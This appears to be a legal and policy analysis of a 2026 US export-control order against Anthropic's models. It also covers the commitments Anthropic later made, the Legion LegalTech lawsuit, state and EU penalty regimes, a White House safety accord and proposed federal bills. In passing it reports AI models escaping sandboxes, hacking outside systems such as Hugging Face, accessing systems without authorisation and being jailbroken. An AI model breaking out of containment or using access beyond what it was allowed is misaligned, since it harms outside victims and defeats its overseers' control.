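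BIS has also answered companies' questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions. The table is based on the letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), the summary of a 2011 opinion in Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014).

| Year | Question | BIS's answer | What helps the government |
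|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Do the rules cover renting out computing power? | No, and the provider need not ask users' nationality | Non-public technical help in using the service can count as technology |
| 2011 | Is it a deemed export if foreign staff maintain a provider's servers? | Not of the customers' content on them | Staff access to other controlled technology may need a licence |
| 2014 | Does letting someone use software in the cloud export the software? | No | BIS added that there "may be export of technology" |

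Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown noted in June that BIS still had them on its website. If BIS now considers remote access an export, it has changed its position through a private letter to one company.

The government can argue that a language model differs from the services in the 2009 and 2014 cases, where customers sent in their own data and got it back processed. Someone who asks Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a program and write an exploit gets technical knowledge they did not have, which is more like hiring a consultant than renting a computer. The 2009 letter also says that different facts could lead to different obligations.

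BIS's distinction looks somewhat artificial from a security point of view. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out in 2014 that a foreigner uses hosted software exactly as if it were on their own computer. But BIS chose the distinction, and a court could reasonably expect the agency to explain a change.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers that BIS lacks this power now, since otherwise Congress would not need to grant it. The bill is fair but limited evidence for this, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about an existing power, and a vote by one chamber does not settle what an earlier law means. BIS's own opinions strengthen the inference.

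### Distillation and dangerous answers

Commerce could argue that repeated access eventually lets users copy the model through distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might copy it this way, but the report had a single source and Anthropic said officials never raised the issue.

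The Harvard essay replies by comparing model access to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which computers run in a form called object code. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR excludes object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. Distillation also requires so many answers that the concern would better support limits on bulk use than a ban on a single question from Toronto.

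Rozenshtein suggests treating the model's individual answers as the technology. A working exploit could be information necessary for a cyberattack tool that the rules cover, and Anthropic plainly releases that information when it sends the text to a user. This avoids the problem that the model never leaves Anthropic's servers.

This theory is probably the government's best, but it does not fit the order well. Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole, although most of their answers contain nothing the rules control. The Harvard essay adds that answers a model has not yet produced are at most potential access. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. A court would then have to examine the technical dispute between Anthropic and the government.

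Other powers deal with services more directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) requires Americans to get a licence for certain activities that support foreign military intelligence. That requirement would fit an online service better than an export rule would, but it is not among the grounds Mayer Brown lists. It also would not easily justify cutting off other users. According to the Harvard essay, Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Those sanctions rest on a different statute and have no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

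### From named countries to the whole world

Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person, while section 744.22 names a short list of countries. Mayer Brown says this use of the rule has no precedent. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters about semiconductor exports to China, but the letters concern specific counterparties.

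The rule's text gives the government a better argument than its country list suggests. BIS has to find a risk that an item will reach military intelligence in a listed country, but the rule does not expressly limit which destinations a licence requirement can cover. It also applies to those intelligence services "wherever located". A Russian military intelligence officer could open an account from Paris under a false name. If Anthropic cannot distinguish that officer from a genuine customer there, restricting access in Paris would help prevent diversion to Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis.

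However, the rule allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports", and Lutnick restricted every export of both models. If the risk that a spy might pose as a customer were enough to justify this, BIS could use the same rule to stop foreign sales of almost any sensitive online product, and the list of countries would have little purpose. The diversion argument is weaker for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because Anthropic had chosen the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and could presumably check who they were.

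The emerging-technology power could support a worldwide control more easily. The Secretary must still consider existing country restrictions and the likely users when deciding how strict to make it. Lutnick would have to explain why a company in Canada needed the same treatment as one in Russia.

### Published items and informational materials

The EAR does not cover software that its maker has widely disseminated. According to the Harvard essay, this exception is a plausible defence for Anthropic, which said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people.

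But the defence conflicts with Anthropic's best argument about exports, which is that users never receive the model. If they don't receive it, it is hard to say Anthropic has published it. A lawyer could still argue in the alternative that access does not release the model, so there was no export, or that if access does release it, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public before the order. The second argument would not help with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

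Legion made a related argument about informational materials, which the Berman Amendment, a provision of US sanctions law, protects from government control. Section 4817 expressly bars the Secretary from using the emerging-technology power on technology that the sanctions statute protects, although the EAR generally lacks such a limit, as the Harvard essay notes. If a court accepted that a model or its answers are informational materials, the amendment could therefore restrict Lutnick's use of that power, one of his two grounds, but it would not restrict the military-intelligence rule in the same way.

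### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, which makes software that drafts and manages legal cases, filed its complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. Legion had a contract to use Fable 5, and its developers in Canada lost access. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order. Legion also sought a preliminary injunction to stop the government enforcing the order during the case.

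MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the main sanctions statute) and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge most federal agencies' decisions as unlawful or arbitrary.

The APA claim faced an obstacle because section 4821 of ECRA exempts functions under that Act from the APA's ordinary judicial review. A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly went beyond the powers Congress gave them. Either is harder to prove than poor reasoning, so a judge might have upheld the order even if they thought it unwise and badly explained.

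Legion also had to show that the government had caused its loss, since Anthropic had switched off the model. Legion argued that Anthropic had "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences". Lutnick's letter supports this because it threatened criminal penalties. The government could have replied that the order left Legion's American staff free to use Fable 5 and that Anthropic chose to cut everyone off, but the order directly covered the Canadian developers, who were foreign persons.

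Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Judges can sometimes let a case continue when the government has stopped the challenged conduct but could easily resume it, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Legion did not pursue that argument, so there is no judgment on the June order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Her firm's published criticism of the June terms comes from lawyers who had already opposed the order in court.

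### What Congress asked and what BIS answered

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked him to name every legal authority he relied on. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the identification process for emerging technology and, if not, why it could skip that process. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published, cites paragraph (b)(2)(B) of section 4817 for the process, but the notice and comment requirement is in (a)(2)(C). They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick granted partial relief.

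At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order (S&P Global, 2026). He insisted that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call.

When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. This makes CAISI's findings central to the order's factual basis. If they were as favourable as Anthropic says, the department would need other evidence of an unacceptable risk. It may have some, perhaps about diversion, but Kessler did not describe any in the reported testimony.

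Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignores the review process in the June executive order, and that companies have now learned this. That process is voluntary, so Kessler was telling developers that they might face export controls if they declined to take part.

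On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick and other senior officials (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but argued that unpredictable restrictions encourage customers to switch to Chinese models. They asked whether the government would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and how a company could rebut the evidence or appeal.

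They also asked what law allows officials to seek changes to a model while threatening an export control, and how officials record such requests. The legal question applies to the terms of the deal as well as the original order. An appeal process would help a restricted company but do little for one that changes its product after a private warning.

### Can Commerce obtain by agreement what it could not order?

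Even if the June order was lawful, Commerce may not have had the authority to order everything Anthropic later promised. Export law regulates the transfer of items to foreign persons. Anthropic's promise to report "any malicious activity" also covers an American who uses Fable 5 to defraud another American. Its promise to work with the government on future models covers products that nobody has restricted and that may not exist yet.

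The government has a reasonable defence. Companies often settle disputes with regulators by promising more than a court would have ordered, and both sides can benefit. The government lifted the restriction on Anthropic's models within 18 days, whereas a licence application would have faced a presumption of denial. Anthropic was also already doing some of the promised work with officials.

A settlement is easier to defend when the regulator had a sound legal claim to give up. If Commerce could not lawfully restrict the models, it got lasting commitments without giving up anything it was entitled to. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of criminal penalties makes the government's voluntary framework coercive in practice, and Kessler's testimony supports that view.

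US courts apply the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions to some bargains of this kind. It generally bars the government from making people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even if the government could have refused the benefit altogether. The doctrine does not appear in Legion's reported claims or the senators' letter. Legion sued a week before Lutnick set out the final terms, so its complaint concerned the order, not the commitments.

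To use the doctrine, Anthropic would have to identify a right it had given up, most likely freedom of speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that computer code can be speech. EFF argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns. If a court agreed, a duty to consult officials before releasing a model could resemble government review of a book before publication.

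The encryption disputes are an imperfect comparison because they were about publishing software, while Anthropic sells access to a model and keeps the model itself secret. The government could also argue that it was worried about what Mythos can do to a computer system, not about any idea it expresses. EFF accepts that AI models raise new questions and that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation. It objects to the June controls partly because officials applied them to one company and left similar models alone.

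Unequal treatment also matters to a different speech argument, that the government restricted Anthropic's models to punish it for its views. Anthropic has already won on a similar claim in a separate case. In February and March 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the military, the government designated the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin ruled against these measures in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still pending in a Washington appeals court.

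The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence for the February and March measures as "slim". The judgment shows that courts will examine a national-security justification when a company alleges retaliation. It does not rule on the June order, which used a different power and followed a specific report of a jailbreak. To prove that the June order was retaliatory, Anthropic would have to show that officials would have treated another company's model differently. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make that harder, although OpenAI received a request rather than a binding order like Anthropic's.

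Anthropic is best placed to challenge the terms, but it also has the most to lose by doing so. It accepted them voluntarily, at least formally, and a lawsuit could provoke the restriction it was trying to avoid. Its competitors are not bound by the commitments, and its customers would struggle to show that a promise to consult officials had harmed them.

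## What happens if a developer breaks the terms

Anthropic might defeat a second export-control order in court, but the order would take effect long before a judge ruled on it. The Commerce Department can therefore punish a broken promise within hours. California, New York and the EU can fine a developer only after establishing a violation, which takes months at least. Companies that break the White House's September accord on AI safety face no official penalty.

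### The clause on bringing back the controls

In his 30 June letter, which set out Anthropic's commitments, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Spencer Fane quotes it. His 26 June letter had mentioned only changed circumstances, according to Axios.

The first ground, a change in circumstances, is broader because the restrictions could be reimposed even if Anthropic kept every promise. A serious new jailbreak might count as such a change, and so might new intelligence about who is using Mythos 5.

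Breaking a commitment carries no fine. Penalties become possible only if Commerce reimposes the licence requirement and Anthropic then lets a foreign national use a model without a licence. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for that in June, according to News Times (2026). Officials could also impose something milder than a full ban. They allowed named users on 26 June, so they could presumably restrict Mythos 5 alone or stop Anthropic from adding new partners.

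Lutnick set no criteria for using the clause, so Anthropic can't tell whether one late report would be a breach or whether officials would wait for a pattern. He did not promise notice, and in June the company had about 90 minutes to comply. He also didn't offer a hearing, which matters when the two sides disagree about the facts, as they did over Amazon's finding. Anthropic can't appeal within the department, so its only recourse is a lawsuit.

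Customers have to protect themselves by contract. Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day suspension was too long for the credits providers usually give for short outages, but perhaps too short to let a customer end its contract. It recommends clauses that expressly cover government action, reduce fees during a shutdown and help the customer move to another model. Customers can also require a developer to warn them of a threatened order. These clauses move some of the cost to the developer, but they can't keep the model running.

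Officials have good reasons to want some of this freedom. If they learn from a secret source that a foreign intelligence service is using a model, a week's notice would give that service a week to get as much out of the model as possible. Detailed criteria could become outdated as attackers change their methods. Discretion can also help the developer, since Lutnick can overlook a minor lapse.

A developer may already have broken the terms. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing outside systems without authorisation. Commerce has announced no new restriction, and Lutnick praised the company's compliance on 2 September, after it had disclosed the first three cases. Officials who wanted to bring back the controls could have cited these cases as a reason.

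But the need for speed only justifies delaying a hearing. Commerce could restrict a model immediately and hear the company's case within days, keeping classified evidence out of public view. Italy's data-protection authority did much the same in 2023, when it spoke to OpenAI's executives within a week of its urgent order on ChatGPT.

Wide discretion also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in did more documented harm than Amazon's test of Fable 5, yet Commerce has announced no export controls on OpenAI. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as OpenAI's cooperation or a lower risk of diversion, but without published criteria, Anthropic and its customers can't tell whether there is one.

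### California and New York

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and must do so in court. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can face a penalty for four things:

- failing to publish or submit a required document;
- making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
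- failing to follow its own safety framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature also exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

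The penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report critical safety incidents, but this section sets no penalty if it doesn't.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million, and it is trivial for the leading developers. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Such a company probably has more to fear from a public lawsuit, and from the internal documents it might have to hand over, than from the penalty.

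On 15 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He had announced a formal investigation in August and served the company with an investigative subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

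The word "knowingly" may matter. The New York Times had reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Bonta will have to prove the allegation, and no court has ruled on it.

Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. It doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which the breach may not have met, and it isn't subject to that law's $1 million limit. A court can also order a defendant to stop the nuisance. California's general laws may therefore be more useful to it here than SB 53, which it wrote for frontier models.

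Private citizens can't sue a developer for breaking SB 53, the National Law Review notes, but they can sue under other laws. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco under California's computer-hacking statute. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its models acted on their own.

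New York's penalties take effect with the rest of the RAISE Act on 1 January 2027. When Governor Hochul signed the original act, her office announced that the state's attorney general would be able to sue large frontier developers that make false statements or fail to report. The maximum penalty was to be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, both small sums for these companies.

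New York can also bar a large developer's frontier models from the state if the developer has no current disclosure statement. This is a stronger sanction than a small fine, but it applies only to missing paperwork, so a company whose model had caused a disaster could keep operating there if its filing was up to date.

### The EU's fines and inquiries

The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

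The Commission can also demand information, test a model and restrict or recall it in the EU. It can therefore punish past breaches with a heavy fine and act against a continuing danger. Commerce can restrict a model but can't fine Anthropic for breaking a promise, and the only penalty under California's SB 53 is a fine. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One question was whether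 developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

According to Stanciuc, the Commission was not satisfied with the voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and also wanted them to provide more information about the summer breaches and whether any victims were based in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. More than four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the Commission had not announced a formal case or a fine.

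The AI Office may not have enough staff to move much faster. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned that its resources didn't match its tasks. The office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Mythos.

### The argument over research

A formal case may depend on whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' models broke into outside systems during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission can't act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as the first test of this question.

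People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. However, the exemption seems to protect that kind of work. The Commission would have to explain which duty applied to a company that tested a model it never sold.

The exemption might not apply, because it doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions" and this test ended on another company's servers. But the phrase most naturally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its models in a sandbox.

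The Commission has a better argument where a model was already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when it took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could reply that it was running Sol without the usual safeguards and that a research model did most of the damage. Those points might reduce a fine, but Sol would still be a released model.

If the companies win this argument, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months with few duties under the Act, however much it harmed outsiders. That would be a serious gap, but legislators may have accepted it to leave research alone, in which case they would have to change the text themselves. Other EU laws, including those on data protection, would still apply.

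### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, under its formal title of "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company is to set up four layers of control:

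1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
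4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already had several of these practices in place. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking its terms. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which often acts when a company breaks a public promise to consumers.

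The September text also had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. The table follows Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
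| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

These dates make a broken promise easier to notice, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. But a company could meet that deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies set their own minimum standards, so a company with weak standards could comply as fully as one with strict standards. They agreed only to "aim" to hold the board meeting.

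Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The organisation could discipline its members if they gave it that power. For now, a company that ignored the accord would mainly risk criticism from the White House, its competitors and the press.

A developer might also worry about export controls, which Kessler threatened in July to use against developers that skip the voluntary review of new models. Officials haven't publicly made the same threat about the accord, but the companies know the power exists.

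Criminal law could give the promises some weight too. Also on 3 December, the US Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. In the department's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), an official urges companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. This advice overlaps with the accord. A company under criminal investigation might struggle to defend its compliance programme if it had publicly promised to hire an auditor and never done so.

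### A hypothetical month of silence

Suppose that on 1 April 2027 a developer learns that criminals have jailbroken its released frontier model. They used the model's expert-level help to make a chemical agent and seriously injured 60 people in a European city, but nobody died. The developer fixes the jailbreak that day and informs its board, but tells no one outside the company until 1 May. It has signed the EU Code and the accord, and its annual revenue is €20 billion, a third of which comes from this model.

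By 1 May the developer has missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the 15-day deadlines in California and the EU Code.

| Regime | Possible consequence | Speed | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's terms, if the developer is Anthropic | A new licence requirement, which could take the model offline worldwide | Hours | Low, with no deadline for reporting and no criteria for a response |
| California | Up to $1 million for the missing report, and perhaps as much again for not following its framework | Months before a lawsuit, longer before a penalty | High for the duty and the maximum |
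| New York | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Probably similar to California | High for the duty and the maximum |
| EU | A fine of up to €600 million, and possibly restrictions on the model | Months at least for a fine | High for the duty, low for the size of the fine |
| White House accord | No official penalty, and probably no breach | None | High, because nothing official follows |

A renewed shutdown could cost about as much as a large EU fine. If customers stopped paying while the model was offline, an 18-day shutdown would cost the developer about €330 million (a third of €20 billion, multiplied by 18/365). That is more than half of the EU's maximum fine, before counting customers who left for good. California's maximum penalty for the missing report is less than half an hour of the developer's revenue.

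The shutdown would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, and in this case it would protect hardly anyone, because the developer fixed the jailbreak a month earlier. A fine is a better response to a failure to report a problem that has already been fixed. If the jailbreak still worked on 1 May, Commerce's ability to act quickly would matter much more. California took about four months to sue OpenAI over a breach that was already public, and a chemical attacker could do a great deal of harm in that time.

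Predictability affects what the developer does on 1 April. That day, its lawyers could work out when the state and EU reports were due and the maximum penalty for missing each one. An on-time report would avoid those penalties. Under Lutnick's terms, they would know that Anthropic had to tell the government, but not whether a month was too long to wait. They might also fear that an honest report would bring back the controls. The threat of renewed controls could make a cautious company report immediately, but it could also frighten a company into keeping quiet.

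If the attack had injured 40 people, California and New York probably would not require a report, because California's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York's law follows, sets the threshold at more than 50. The EU would still require a report, because one serious injury is enough, and Anthropic's promise to report any malicious activity would still apply.

The accord would hardly matter, because it mostly covers how a company supervises itself. This developer fixed the flaw and told its board, so it may have done everything the accord requires. In October, the White House's task force told developers to report security incidents, but no penalty has been announced for ignoring that instruction.

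None of these penalties would follow if the incident stayed secret. Employees are the most likely source of a leak, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. But the legislature removed contractors from that protection, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and contractors run some of the tests in which models have misbehaved. The outside auditors due by 31 December might also discover the incident, but under the accord they would report it to the board, which in this case already knew.

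## Proposals to write these duties into law

No federal statute requires American AI developers in general to take on the duties that Anthropic accepted in June. Legislators and companies have proposed many ways to create such duties, and the proposals differ most in what developers would get in return. Under some, developers that take on national duties would no longer have to follow state AI laws or some other existing rule, while others would impose the duties and offer nothing.

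The proposed trades would offer conditional relief to a whole industry. Their terms would be public, unlike much of Anthropic's deal, but most would exempt developers from state laws rather than lift an order against a particular model.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed trade began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

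In return, developers would have had to disclose information about their models, report critical safety incidents and deal with outside verifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis and could have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers.

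On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

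| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report by release; incident reports |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Public safety framework; yearly audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
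| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Licensed outside assessor, reporting at least every six months |

(The printed bill gives the training threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations. This is evidently a slip.)

A company must pass both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold to move up a tier. The lower revenue threshold is only $50 million over three years, so a heavily funded start-up could count as large well before it reached California's threshold of $500 million in one year. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models.

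The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The licensed assessor would judge whether the framework is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An assessor could therefore accept a considerable risk from a very useful model.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than the states'. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or any loss of control would count, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours, a deadline the bill copies from New York. But the bill does not define loss of control, so it is less clear whether a model that got internet access through a contractor's mistake would count.

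Late reports would also cost more. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a report 27 days late could cost a developer $27 million, compared with $1 million in California.

Developers would have to publish a report by the time they release a model, as in California, but would not have to show officials the model beforehand. If security required a confidential preview, they could send the report to the Commerce Department first and publish it later.

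### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The government could still stop a release. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which generally means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The process has several steps:

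1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which needs written findings. It lasts 90 days and the Secretary can renew it on new findings.
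4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington.

A provisional order can last up to 45 days, and until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it. Under this bill, Anthropic's 18-day shutdown could therefore have begun and ended without a judge reviewing the evidence. But Anthropic would have received a written order explaining what it had to do to get its models back, and at a hearing it would have seen the information the Secretary relied on.

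The bill would also weaken the Secretary's bargaining position by requiring the Secretary to lift an order once its stated criteria were met or the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, Lutnick could not have kept a safe model offline until Anthropic made promises about future ones.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. These penalties are much heavier than those for a late report, and they apply to a restriction with published rules.

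Officials might avoid this process, however. The bill makes it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict or place conditions on a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could cite that risk to use export controls again. Officials in a similar case would have good reason to avoid the bill's process, since Amazon's findings alone would probably not have met its high standard.

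### What the states would give up

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. It is unclear whether the word "new" protects laws already in force, such as SB 53. The sponsors probably don't intend to protect those laws, since they want a single national standard, but a court might have to decide.

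States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's public-nuisance claim against OpenAI would probably survive. They could also protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't fall clearly within any of these three areas, and the FRONTIER Act has no such protections.

A state attorney general could also opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold.

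The timing is the weakest part of the trade. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have six months to set up a way to report incidents. The bill does not delay the clause that displaces state laws, so California's rules could lapse before their federal replacements were in place.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* most recently listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House had also referred it to the science committee.

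### The Senate draft and OpenAI's blueprint

In September, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune worked on a bill that proposed another trade. It was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027, according to sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The senators had not released the text, but the bill would create a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

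A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators considered letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking such steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty could cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, like the July escapes. But a developer might not know what counts as reasonable until officials or a court told it, much as Anthropic has to guess what Lutnick's terms require.

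The senators soon disagreed over how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

OpenAI proposed on 2 June, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that Congress turn the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into a national law that would displace the state versions. It calls this approach "reverse federalism". Developers would also have to report incidents, protect unreleased model weights and hire independent auditors.

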